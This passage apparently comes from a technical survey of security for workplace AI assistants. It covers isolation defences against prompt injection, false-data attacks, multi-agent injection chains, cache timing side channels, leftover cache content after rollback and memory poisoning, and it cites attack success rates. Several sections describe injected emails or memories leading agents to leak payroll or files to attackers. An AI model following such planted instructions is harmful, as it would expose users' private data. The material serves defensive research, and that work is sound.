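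Labels can also miss information that travels indirectly. Suppose a CaMeL program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the email mentions a deadline. If the email mentions none, `urgent` stays "no" and can keep its trusted label, even though the email determined its value. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CaMeL's interpreter. FIDES doesn't guarantee protection against indirect leaks either. If the assistant emails the provider only when payroll exceeds a budget, the provider learns something when no email arrives.

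### Separating applications

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates an assistant's apps from one another. When an assistant loads apps from many developers into one context, any app can influence the others. IsolateGPT instead gives each app its own model, memory and process, together called a spoke. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses an app and passes it the data it needs.

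Apps can't communicate directly. If the email app needs a file from the cloud drive, ordinary code in its spoke sends a request to the hub in a fixed format. The hub compares the request with a plan it made before any app ran, then asks the user for permission and adds a warning if the request is unexpected.

In one test, a malicious email contained instructions for the assistant to steal a document from the user's cloud drive and delete the evidence. The attack worked on a version with one shared context. In IsolateGPT, the email could still manipulate the email app, but the app couldn't reach the drive without the user's consent. In Ana's case, the request for the salary file would stop at this consent requirement.

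Wu and colleagues then ran 1,598 attacks with GPT-4. About 20% succeeded against the shared version. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, always with a warning, and how many of those would have succeeded depends on the user. People approve most permission prompts, so counting all of these attacks as blocked would be unwise, although a rare and specific warning may get more attention than a routine prompt.

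IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of ordinary queries, and on the tests that used apps, its results were as correct as those of the version without isolation. It doesn't try to prevent an attack that stays inside one app. If the email app can both read and send mail, an injection can still make it request permission to send a private message to a stranger, and only the user's refusal would prevent it.

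This design makes the most sense when the apps come from developers the company doesn't trust. For a company's own email and payroll tools, labels are more precise, because they stay attached to the data after the user approves a transfer.

### Results from 2026

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the dual-model pattern. The newest tests mostly support their security, but their effect on task performance is less settled. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an agent without it, but later measurements are less favorable.

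*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using attacks that a language model rewrote after seeing which attempts had succeeded. When the classifier PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time and rewritten ones 28%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, and rewording attacks doesn't help much against it because its checks don't depend on the wording. However, it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent, which checks individual tool calls, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, but rewritten attacks succeeded against it 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini.

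Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL. These runs used no data policies, so the improvement came entirely from fixing the plan in advance.

On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Most failures happened because the model had to commit to a program before seeing any data and couldn't add a step when the data showed that one was needed.

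AgentDojo's standard attacks are now too easy to show how much protection isolation adds to the best models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 without any defence, which makes the drawbacks of isolation look hard to justify, but the attacks were fixed and their designs were several years old. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large public competition, attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested. The case for isolation rests more on its guarantee, which doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks.

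The guarantee depends on a good policy. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that no adaptive attack on its agent, CoDA, succeeded in the AgentDojo benchmark, but the test supplied an ideal policy for each task. A company has to write its own, and a policy that omits the salary file won't protect it.

Isolation also makes a system slower and more expensive to run. FIDES makes extra model calls whenever it queries a variable, and Costa and colleagues did not try to make it efficient. Combining several queries into one call would reduce the number of calls.

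### False content in a permitted field

An attacker doesn't always need to give an instruction. If the assistant asks the quarantined model for the provider's bank account number, the attacker can supply a false one. The plan is unchanged and the answer has the right format, but the money goes to the wrong account.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler version in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. A mail tool might return an email's sender and body as separate fields. The mail server verifies the sender, but anyone can write the body. An attacker can write a body that looks like a second email from a different sender, and the model may read the result as two emails. Ordinary software would reject the imitation because its punctuation is wrong, but models often accept it.

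Attacks using false data worked in 31% to 43% of tests on JSON, a common data format, across six models from late 2025. Some agents had defences that limited injected instructions to a success rate of 0.7% or less, but false data still succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. Plan-then-execute and the dual-model pattern don't prevent these attacks, because the agent is still doing the user's task, but with the wrong facts.

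Labels can prevent this attack if they are detailed enough to show where each value came from. The harness can then require that recipients and account numbers come from the company's own records, and refuse any value from an email body. It can also add random characters to field names so that an attacker can't imitate them. Adding these characters cut the attack success rate on GPT-5.2 from 41.8% to 3.0% when the attacker didn't try to guess them. Neither measure helps when the provider's email is the only source for a fact. If an attacker changes "March" to "April" in that email, someone has to notice the error.

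### Plans that depend on outside text

Some tasks can't have a fixed plan. When Ana asks the assistant to follow the checklist in an attachment, the attachment determines which tools it needs. Costa and colleagues found that 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks required actions that depended on data the agent had not yet read. The share was more than 40% for its banking and Slack tasks.

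Tasks that let a document choose the agent's actions are the most dangerous, because an injected step in a to-do list, for example, looks like any other item. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left to outside text. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request.

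FIDES can partly contain attacks in untrusted text by having the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of actions. For example, the model might read an email and choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the message. An attacker can then make the model choose the wrong action but can't add a new one. This works if every action on the list is fairly harmless, and it gets riskier as the list gets longer.

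If a checklist is open-ended, Ana can read it herself and tell the assistant which steps to carry out. Her approval turns those steps into trusted instructions, but the assistant saves her less work.

### Sub-agents, shared files and credentials

Larger assistants often divide work among sub-agents, for example one that reads databases and another that sends messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that running CaMeL in each sub-agent does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

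In one demonstration, a user asked a multi-agent system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled the text safely, as a variable. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which trusted the entire request, including the pasted text, as coming from its user. The notification agent wrote a new plan and emailed the data to the outsider.

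They also prove that this problem is general, assuming that any agent can be asked to use one tool and pass its result to another. In a system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source, some request will put untrusted text into another agent's instructions. An attacker can therefore influence that agent's plan, even though every agent follows its plan.

The fix, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into two parts. One part holds instructions, and the interpreter blocks any tool result from entering it. The other holds data in variables, which keep their labels as they move. This stopped the remaining 0.2% of attacks, but the share of tasks completed on the industrial benchmark fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

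Multi-CaMeL covers agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes requests from a single parent. Securing agents that share a folder or a message queue is still an open problem. One agent can save an attacker's text in a file that another agent later reads as instructions, so the label marking the text as untrusted has to stay with the file. Until the harness can do that, the safest approach is to treat every shared file as untrusted.

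Shared credentials can undo the separation between sub-agents. If the sub-agent that reads outside email holds the same access token as the one that queries payroll, an injection may reach payroll without crossing between agents. The email reader should have a token that covers only the mailbox, or no token if the harness fetches the mail. It should also start each job without the history of the last one, because that history may contain text from an earlier attacker.

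## Sessions and shared caches

A mail-reading sub-agent that starts every job with an empty history has a very short session. Ana's session is much longer because she may return to the same conversation for weeks.

A session has to link a user, that user's permissions, a conversation history and an expiry time. If the harness finds a history by its ID alone, Ben can open Ana's conversation by entering the ID. If the harness copies Ana's permissions when a conversation starts and never checks them again, she keeps them after she changes jobs. Without an expiry time, anyone who finds her laptop open can continue her conversation.

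Engineers use the word "session" for several kinds of state, which end at different times.

| State | What it holds | Who keeps it | When it usually ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login session | Proof that Ana logged in | Identity provider and harness | Logout or timeout |
| Conversation | Messages and tool results | Harness | When Ana or a retention rule deletes it |
| Tool connection | Unfinished work, such as a draft payment run | The tool's server | Depends on the tool |
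| Inference state | KV cache of processed tokens | Inference server | Minutes to days later |

Logging out normally ends only the login session, and persistent memories outlast all four. At logout, the harness should delete its access tokens, cancel pending tool calls and stop background jobs that Ana hasn't asked it to finish. It can keep the conversation for tomorrow, but only a new login by Ana should reopen it.

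A role change is harder. If Ana moves from payroll to marketing, the harness should apply her new permissions at her next request, without waiting for her next login. But her old conversations contain salaries, and the payroll service can't protect figures already in the history. The harness could record which permission each tool result required and leave out results that Ana could no longer fetch. But summaries mix results together, so archiving the old payroll conversations is simpler and safer.

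Users can change tasks within a session without saying so. When Ana finishes with the pension provider and asks for help planning a team lunch, the provider's email is still in the context and the assistant can still query payroll. Starting a new conversation with a new, narrower access token fixes both problems. The harness can't always detect when a task has ended, but it can let payroll access expire once the reply to the provider is sent.

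### Why MCP dropped its sessions

Until July 2026, an MCP server could give each client a session ID. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) shows how this worked on one server. The client sent an initial request, the server stored the connection in memory under a new ID, and the client included that ID in every later request. Those requests had to reach the same machine, unless the machines shared a session store.

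Developers never agreed on what an MCP session was. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reports that ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one open until they closed. For example, a payroll server that tied a draft payment run to the session would lose the draft before ChatGPT's next call. With a desktop program, the server would share the draft among all of a user's conversations. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the security risk that two conversations can share state through one server, allowing instructions from one to influence the other.

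A session also gave everything in it the same scope. In Alexander's example, several sub-agents shopping for one order need a shared cart but separate browsers, and no single session boundary allows both.

Under the July specification, each request must make sense without the ones before it. A server that needs to keep track of unfinished work returns a handle (an identifier such as a cart number), which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. Sub-agents can share one cart handle while each has its own browser handle.

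Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* attributes the change mainly to operational problems rather than security. Sessions made servers hard to scale, and a restart could lose them. Few servers will have to change much. In Alexander's random sample of 1,000 open-source servers, 90% never referred to the session ID, 2.5% stored application state under it, and 0.5% tied authentication data to it.

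Besides unfinished work, some designs had relied on the session for the caller's identity, the caller's permissions and the link between related calls in the audit log (Nwodo and Garg, *Governance as Infrastructure*, 2026). A server now has to establish these for every request. This helps with Ana's role change, because the server can't rely on a decision it made on Monday morning. It also requires a permission decision for every tool call, and a single task can involve dozens of calls. Nwodo and Garg warn that if those decisions are slow, teams will fall back on a broad shared credential, which brings back the confused deputy problem.

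### When Ben presents Ana's handle

Suppose Ana's assistant starts a draft payment run, and the payroll server returns a handle for it. Ana pastes part of the chat, including the handle, into a project ticket. Ben's assistant reads the ticket and asks the payroll server to open that run. Alexander expects this kind of exposure because handles end up in chat logs, sub-agents' prompts and copied text.

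The server should make these checks:

1. **The headers match the body.** A gateway may read only a request's headers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the server must reject a mismatch, or the gateway could approve one operation while the server runs another.
2. **The access token is valid for this server**, as Model Context Protocol (2026) requires. Ben's is genuine, so he passes.
3. **Ben may use this tool.** Suppose he may, because contractors use it to see their own payments.
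4. **The handle belongs to Ben.** The server takes Ben's user ID from the verified access token and looks for a record stored under that ID and the handle together. Ana's run is stored under her ID, so the server finds nothing.
5. **The handle is still live, and its owner may still see the data.** This check would stop Ana herself after her move to marketing.

Only the fourth check stops Ben. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication, but only recommends making handles random and tying them to users. Ben has authenticated with his own access token, so a server that skips the fourth check arguably breaks no mandatory rule, which is too weak a standard for payroll.

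Developers have missed this check before. Descope notes that the old guidance told servers to store session state under both the user ID and the session ID. Yet Alexander found that the session manager in MCP's Python toolkit checked only the session ID, so any logged-in user with a leaked ID could take over the session. Descope worries that developers will miss the check more often with handles, because a handle such as a cart number looks like business data and programmers may not see it as a security risk. A company can test for the flaw by logging in as one user and presenting another's handle.

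Strict ownership also prevents Ana from sharing the run with the finance director. The server can instead keep a list of people who may open it, as online document services do. If a server has no login, the handle is the only credential, and Alexander recommends giving it at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. According to Vaswani, companies that still serve clients built around the old sessions have to run the old code alongside the new. They therefore need the ownership check in both.

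### Reusing processed prompts

The inference server can also mix users' data, and handles do not prevent this. Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt and stores the intermediate results in the KV cache. Each token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same prefix have the same results up to the point where they differ. The server can reuse the results for that shared prefix.

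Prompt caching saves a lot of time and money because an assistant sends the same system prompt and tool descriptions with every request. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that it cuts the delay before the first token by up to 80% and the cost of input by up to 90%. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the usual price of cached input as 10% of the normal rate and the default cache lifetime as five minutes.

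Ben can't read Ana's text through this cache, because he only gets a match by sending the same text himself. But a match makes the reply start sooner, so he can tell that somebody sent that text recently. He could test whether anyone has been working on a letter that begins "Notice of redundancy". An attacker who makes enough guesses can recover a prompt piece by piece. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists two earlier attacks with success rates of 89% to 99%, at roughly 110 to 310 requests per recovered token.

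Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account and measured how long the first token of the reply took to arrive. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for fresh prompts, and counted a difference only if it would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

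Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did this for an embedding model, but shared GPT-4o mini's cache only within an organisation, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Haiku. After the researchers reported their findings to the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations. The researchers did not try to recover anybody's real prompt.

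Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Isonomy* that providers now share caches only within an account. OpenAI shares them only within an organisation (*Prompt Caching 101*), and Google Cloud limits each cache of Claude prompts to one project (*Prompt caching*).

This protects Ana's company from other companies, but it doesn't protect Ana from Ben, because the assistant sends both users' requests through the company's single account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found the same problem at OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. In late 2025, Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. All three kept customers' caches separate when Fahey called them directly. Through OpenRouter's pooled credentials, all three showed some cache sharing between users, which stopped when users supplied their own keys. The evidence was strong for Groq and Fireworks but weaker for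 OpenAI, where only 4.8% of requests hit another user's cache, though none should have with random prompts.

Sun and Xiao argue that an account is too broad a boundary for cache sharing, even inside one organisation, because an agent sends requests that nobody reviews and a prompt injection can make it probe the cache. They would isolate every request unless it is marked for sharing.

### The price of separate caches

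Chu and colleagues found that giving each user a separate cache increased the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter one. The slowdown depends on whether users repeat their own text or each other's. In one set of long chats, the reuse rate was 31% within users and 9% between them. In a collection of task prompts, it was 0% within users and 63% between them, so separate caches would eliminate all of the benefit of reuse.

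Giving each account its own cache reduces a provider's capacity less when customers mostly repeat their own earlier requests. Sun and Xiao ran two workloads on two server instances at full load. With separate caches, the system handled 94.5% as many requests as with one shared cache on one workload, and 80.2% as many on the other. At 80.2%, a provider would need about 25% more machines to handle the same traffic.

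Much of this cost is avoidable. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, adds a secret value for each user, called a salt, to the keys under which the server files its cached blocks. Each key depends on the one before it:

$$k_i = H(k_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad k_0 = \sigma_p$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$th block of tokens, $H$ is a hash function and $\sigma_p$ is the salt for user $p$. Ana's and Ben's keys differ from the first block on, so neither user's keys can match the other's. The salt can also go in at the point where users' prompts start to differ. Users then share the cache for the system prompt but not for anything after it. Addagada estimates from a simulation that this keeps 93% of the cache's benefit.

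The shared part of the cache has to be text whose use reveals nothing. Sun and Xiao note that even a match on a public document shows that somebody used it, and when. By this standard, a system prompt sent with every employee's request is safe to share, but a published report that only the legal team is reading isn't.

Other systems share more of the cache and try to hide the sharing. Chu and colleagues' SafeKV treats each block as private until detectors classify it as safe to share. This raised throughput by up to 2.66 times compared with isolation, but the detectors can misclassify blocks. Sun and Xiao's Isonomy keeps one cache for everyone. When a request matches something in the cache, Isonomy delays the reply until it would have been ready without the match. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty, this cut a timing attacker's advantage from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07.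 The faster of its two versions kept about 98% of the throughput of full sharing.

Isonomy assumes that an attacker can't detect the saved work from the speed of other requests. Sun and Xiao found no sign that customers of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could. A second paper, *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), proves that the saved work can be hidden only up to a limit, because any benefit a customer can observe is also a signal. If nothing leaks, the provider keeps all the savings and customers gain nothing from one another's caches. For an office assistant, sharing the cached system prompt and keeping separate caches for everything after it seems the better choice. The open-source servers vLLM and SGLang already let a company confine reuse to a chosen group of requests, but each group then has to process the system prompt for itself because it can't reuse anything cached outside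 the group.

### Reusing finished answers

Some harnesses save more by storing whole answers. The harness converts each new question into a vector $q$, compares it with the vector $q'$ of an earlier question, and returns the stored answer if

$$sim(q, q') \geq \tau$$

where $sim$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a threshold. The model doesn't run at all.

Reusing stored answers for similar questions is much more dangerous than sharing a KV cache, because the user receives the content itself. Suppose Ana asks for March's payroll total. An hour later, Ben asks how much the company paid its staff in March, and the harness gives him Ana's answer. The harness never queries the payroll service for Ben, so the service can't refuse his request. The cache can also return the wrong answer without any breach, since questions about March and April have very similar vectors. Chu and colleagues point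 out that these caches also leak information through timing.

Using the reader lists from information-flow control, the harness can store each answer with a list of the people who may read everything that went into it, and check that list before looking at similarity. It must also drop the answer when the data or the permissions change. A simpler policy is to cache only answers drawn from documents that every user can read, such as the holiday policy.

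### Ordinary caches and the ChatGPT bug

Application caches store results such as file lists and database queries so that software doesn't have to fetch them again. Each result's key has to include everything the result depends on. If the harness saves Ana's list of payroll files under the folder's name alone, Ben will get her list when he requests the same folder.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now requires servers to label the lists and documents they return with how long a client may treat them as fresh and whether a shared cache may store them ("public") or not ("private"). Nwodo and Garg warn that marking a tool list "public" leaks information between customers if the list varies with users' permissions. The same mistake on a document could expose its contents.

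On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the problem to an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis, a cache. The library sent requests over shared connections and matched replies to requests by their order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the next request on that connection could receive the leftover reply. This usually caused an error, but if the data had the expected type, the user saw somebody else's information. A change to OpenAI's servers that day had sharply increased cancellations.

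The bug may also have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. It involved neither an attacker nor the language model. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. Any harness can add this check by storing the owner's ID in each cached item and comparing it with the requesting user's ID at every read.

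### Rejected text that stays in the cache

A cache can also retain text that has been deleted from a user's session. Suppose the assistant reads an email that gives a new address for payroll reports, then drafts a message to that address. Ana rejects the draft, and the harness deletes both the email and the draft from the conversation. If the harness reuses the same KV cache across turns to save time, the cache still holds both in processed form, and the model still draws on them.

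In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this with an agent that had to choose where to send a sensitive file. An earlier, rejected branch of the conversation had named an attacker's address. They sent the same final request twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned conversation. With the old cache, the agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases, although the address appeared nowhere in the request. With the rebuilt cache, it never did.

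The same 25 cases failed whether the researchers deleted the rejected text from the conversation or left it in the prompt. When they replaced only the attacker's address in the old cache with neutral tokens of equal length, all 25 failures disappeared, so the address was the cause.

The 63 cases covered seven open-weight models, each tested with three sources for the rejected text and three strengths of wording. Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each failed all nine cases, and three other models failed none. The 25 failures are therefore weak evidence of how often a current frontier model would fail.

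The attack also requires that an attacker's text enter a branch that the application later abandons, that the application keep the KV cache, and that the same session go on to take a sensitive action. The attacker doesn't have to cause the rollback. Caches that match on exact text, such as vLLM's, are safe because the deleted text no longer matches anything. Zhang and Yang don't know how commercial providers' hidden caches behave. The most likely victims are companies that run their own models and pass a cache object between turns, a documented method in the popular Transformers library.

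A rollback feature in the agent software doesn't solve this. LangGraph, a widely used framework, rolled the conversation back correctly, but the file still went to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases. A prompt telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced failures from 25 to 14 in a set of 45.

The harness can fix this by restoring the cache along with the conversation. It can rebuild the cache, cut it back to the last accepted point, or load a copy saved before the branch began. Each method stopped every attack the researchers tried it on. Zhang and Yang estimate that repairing one session on a server shared by 64 customers takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds for clearing everyone's cache.

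Shah and Kathrotia say that a complete rollback must also undo changes to files, session history and persistent memory, and that an approval Ana gave in the rejected branch must not become usable again. If a provider hides its cache, they say the harness should record that it could not check the cache.

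## Limits on persistent memory

A rollback can undo a memory write only if somebody notices the problem in time, and a persistent memory can go unnoticed for months. Suppose the assistant finishes the pension provider's request in March and saves a note with the provider's deadline and email address. In April the harness loads the note into a new session, so Ana doesn't have to explain the job again. If an attacker supplied the address, the assistant sends April's payroll total to the attacker, even though the email containing the address left the context weeks earlier.

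Outside text can also become more trusted once it is stored in memory. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that harnesses often put retrieved memories in the system prompt. Text that first arrived as a tool result then returns later in the part of the prompt that models trust most, and defences built for tool results no longer apply to it.

The harness can limit a memory by storing its owner, its source, the task it belongs to, its expiry date and what it may authorise alongside it. These have to be database fields that the model can't edit, because anyone can write "Ana confirmed this" into the text of a note.

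### Who may write

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) describes four ways an agent can end up storing information. Text it reads may include an instruction to remember a fact. Its system prompt may include an instruction to save whatever seems useful. The harness may store a summary of a long conversation, or the agent may turn a finished job into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases the model chooses what to keep, so an attacker only has to make something look worth keeping.

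Procedures are the riskiest kind of memory because they tell the agent what to do. If the agent also refines its procedures after each run, it may treat a malicious step as proven just because the step caused no error.

Memory poisoning means planting harmful content in an agent's persistent memory so that it affects later sessions. Dash and colleagues tried it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and succeeded in about half of their attempts on average. Agents that wrote and read memory more freely were easier to poison. Prompt injection defences gave only partial protection, because a false claim about a company's payment policy, for example, contains no command for a detector to find.

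An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory from an ordinary user account. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called MINJA on agents that save past questions with the reasoning behind each answer, then reuse similar ones as examples. The attacker could only ask questions and read the replies. With a series of questions, the attacker led a medical agent to save records that treated one patient's data as belonging to another. When a different user later asked about the first patient, the agent copied the false reasoning and looked up the second.

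The MINJA attack got its records into memory 98.2% of the time and changed the later answer 76.8% of the time across a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the rates are out of date. The attack mainly requires a memory store that all users share, which many companies still have. If each user has a separate store, an attacker's questions can't put anything in another user's store unless the attacker takes over that user's account.

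A harness can also sign each entry with a secret key and ignore entries without a valid signature. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) found that this cut the success rate of attacks by someone with direct write access to the database from 93–100% to zero. But the harness also signs Ben's entries, because he is a legitimate user, and any note that the assistant writes after reading an attacker's email. The signature proves only that an entry came through the harness, not who supplied the idea.

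### Planted in one session, active in another

An attacker can also plant a memory without having an account. In the Trojan Hippo attack, the attacker emails the user an instruction, and the assistant saves it as a memory when the user asks it to read the inbox. The memory has no effect until a later session in which the user mentions tax, health, money, a legal case or an identity document. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker.

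Das and colleagues tested this on a simulated email assistant. An automated search rewrote each attack email for up to 40 rounds, and the researchers tried the best version on new cases. They also tested four limits. The table shows how often attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded after 100 harmless sessions, for four kinds of memory: a list of facts the agent maintains, facts extracted by a separate model (with Mem0, a popular system), a searchable archive of old conversations, and old conversations kept in the context window. The last column gives average success on seven kinds of ordinary task with the archive.

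| Limit | List | Mem0 | Archive | Context window | Ordinary tasks (archive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Store only the user's own messages | Not applicable | 10% | 5% | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing after reading outside text | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 71% |
| Cap entries at 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | Not applicable | 89% |
| Block sending after reading outside text or recalling a memory based on it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% |

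The success rate did not decline steadily over the 100 sessions. Some of the remaining 5% figures may not be due to memory, since an assistant with no memory also scored 5%.

The averages don't show which tasks each limit breaks. Storing only the user's messages cut the assistant's recall of its own earlier suggestions from 95% to 25%. Under the third limit, Ana's assistant couldn't save the provider's deadline, because it learned the deadline from an email. The last limit would stop it from doing the job Ana gave it, which is to read the provider's email and answer it in the same session.

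Newer models vary widely in how well they resist these attacks. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, ran the benchmark on four others. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack, GPT-5.4 failed in up to 20% of cases depending on the kind of memory, and Kimi K2.5 in up to 80%. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that agents with low injection success rates within one interaction remain vulnerable when the harmful content arrives earlier and takes effect later.

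### Merging and the loss of a source's limits

Memory systems extract claims from conversations, merge them and rewrite them as short notes. If the provider writes in an email that Ana prefers to send individual salaries, the note may read only "Ana prefers to send individual salaries," without showing that a stranger made the claim.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. Let $\hat{\Pi}(m)$ be the uses that a stored memory $m$ appears to permit, and $\Pi(\ell)$ the uses that its source's true authority $\ell$ permits. The memory has gained authority it shouldn't have if

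$$\hat{\Pi}(m) \nsubseteq \Pi(\ell)$$

A claim can mislead even when it is true and contains no instruction. For example, a calendar tool can correctly report that Thursday is free, but that doesn't mean Ana wants a meeting then.

To measure the effect, Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories for customer-service agents. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it and in the other it came only from another source, such as a third party's report. They ran seven memory-writing methods, most adapted from widely used systems, on each of seven models. Authority collapse appeared in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the one exception left out all 350 unauthorised claims.

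Much of the apparent safety elsewhere also comes from leaving claims out. On average, the systems dropped 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and gave 17.8% too much authority, so about two-thirds of the claims they kept had gained authority. When the researchers required the model to keep the claim, the share with too much authority rose to 55.8%. When they also told it to preserve the speaker and any endorsement, the share fell to 9.9%.

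Models couldn't tell altered memories from real authorisation. When given an altered memory directly, they took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time, compared with 49.4% for the same action when the user really had authorised it. Naming the source in the memory's text helped only a little, and models still took 40.5% of forbidden actions.

Storing an authority label with each memory worked much better. In a complete pipeline, one model identified the message that supported each memory, and ordinary code assigned the label based on whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 (16.9%) to none, while the agent completed about as many authorised tasks as before.

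That pipeline used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which follows labels, to act on the memories. Across all seven models, correct labels still left 2.7% to 5.8% of unauthorised actions, depending on whether the text also named the source. With GPT-5.4 mini the figures were 13.4% and 33.1%. The model can ignore a label that it only reads, so the harness should check the label in code before the tool runs. Labels based on message roles can also misattribute text. If Ana pastes the provider's email into the chat, its text counts as hers.

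*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) prevents the upgrade by applying the join rule for labels to each claim in a merged memory. A claim gets at most the authority of its least trusted source, so one sentence from an outside email doesn't make the rest of the note untrusted. Only a recorded event outside the text, such as Ana's confirmation, can raise a claim's authority.

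### Which memories come back

A harmful memory entry does nothing until the harness retrieves it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, followed single poisoned tool results through 155 series of sessions, with up to 60 tasks in each series. It compared five memory systems, mostly using GPT-5.6 Luna.

When all the tasks were of one kind, such as banking or travel, a basic attack caused the harmful action in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After a second model tuned the attack to each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

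The systems differed more in what they retrieved than in what they stored. Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph of relationships, saved some version of the basic attack in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. A-MEM, which searches linked notes, retrieved it in 90%. For most systems, the agent obeyed the basic attack in only about a quarter of the tasks where the system retrieved it.

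Yang and colleagues also filled the memories with about 48 harmless conversations before a series of mixed tasks began. The poisoned memories then had to compete with these for retrieval, and they influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks. They influenced none with Letta, a system that keeps some memories permanently in the prompt. But with Memora, they still caused at least one harmful action in 45% of runs, and even one is too many for a system that handles payroll.

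In the mixed series, poisoned memories aimed at one kind of task sometimes affected another. A harness can block this by giving each memory a task scope, so that a payroll session loads payroll notes but not notes saved while planning a team lunch.

Each memory also needs an owner. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which a search over pooled memories returned one user's entries to another. Separate stores for each user, a filter on the owner field, or an owner check on each returned entry could block the leak. The survey also describes agents that passed their goals through shared files when they had no memory tool, so the same limits should cover any folder an agent can write to.

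Users can contaminate one another's work without an attacker or a leak. Suppose Ana, preparing a board report, tells the assistant to round figures to the nearest thousand, and the harness saves this in a store that everyone shares. The next week the assistant rounds the amounts on Ben's invoice. Jiang and colleagues cite research on such accidental contamination. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies a more serious version, in which the way a memory records an account's owner affects whether an agent uses that account for someone else.

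A permission filter won't stop Ana's rounding rule from being applied to Ben's work, because Ben may be allowed to read the rule. The harness has to record both who may see a memory and whose work it applies to. The easiest way to do this is to make every memory private by default. Ana can then choose to share a rule and specify whose work it covers.

The harness can also limit how much influence one retrieved entry has. In Sharma's system, it finds the $m$ closest memories and then answers the question five times, each time with a random sample of $k$ of them. A judge model classifies the five answers, and the majority verdict decides which one the user gets. If $t$ of the $m$ memories are poisoned, the chance that a sample contains at least one of them is

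$$p = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-t}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

and the chance that at least three of the five samples do is

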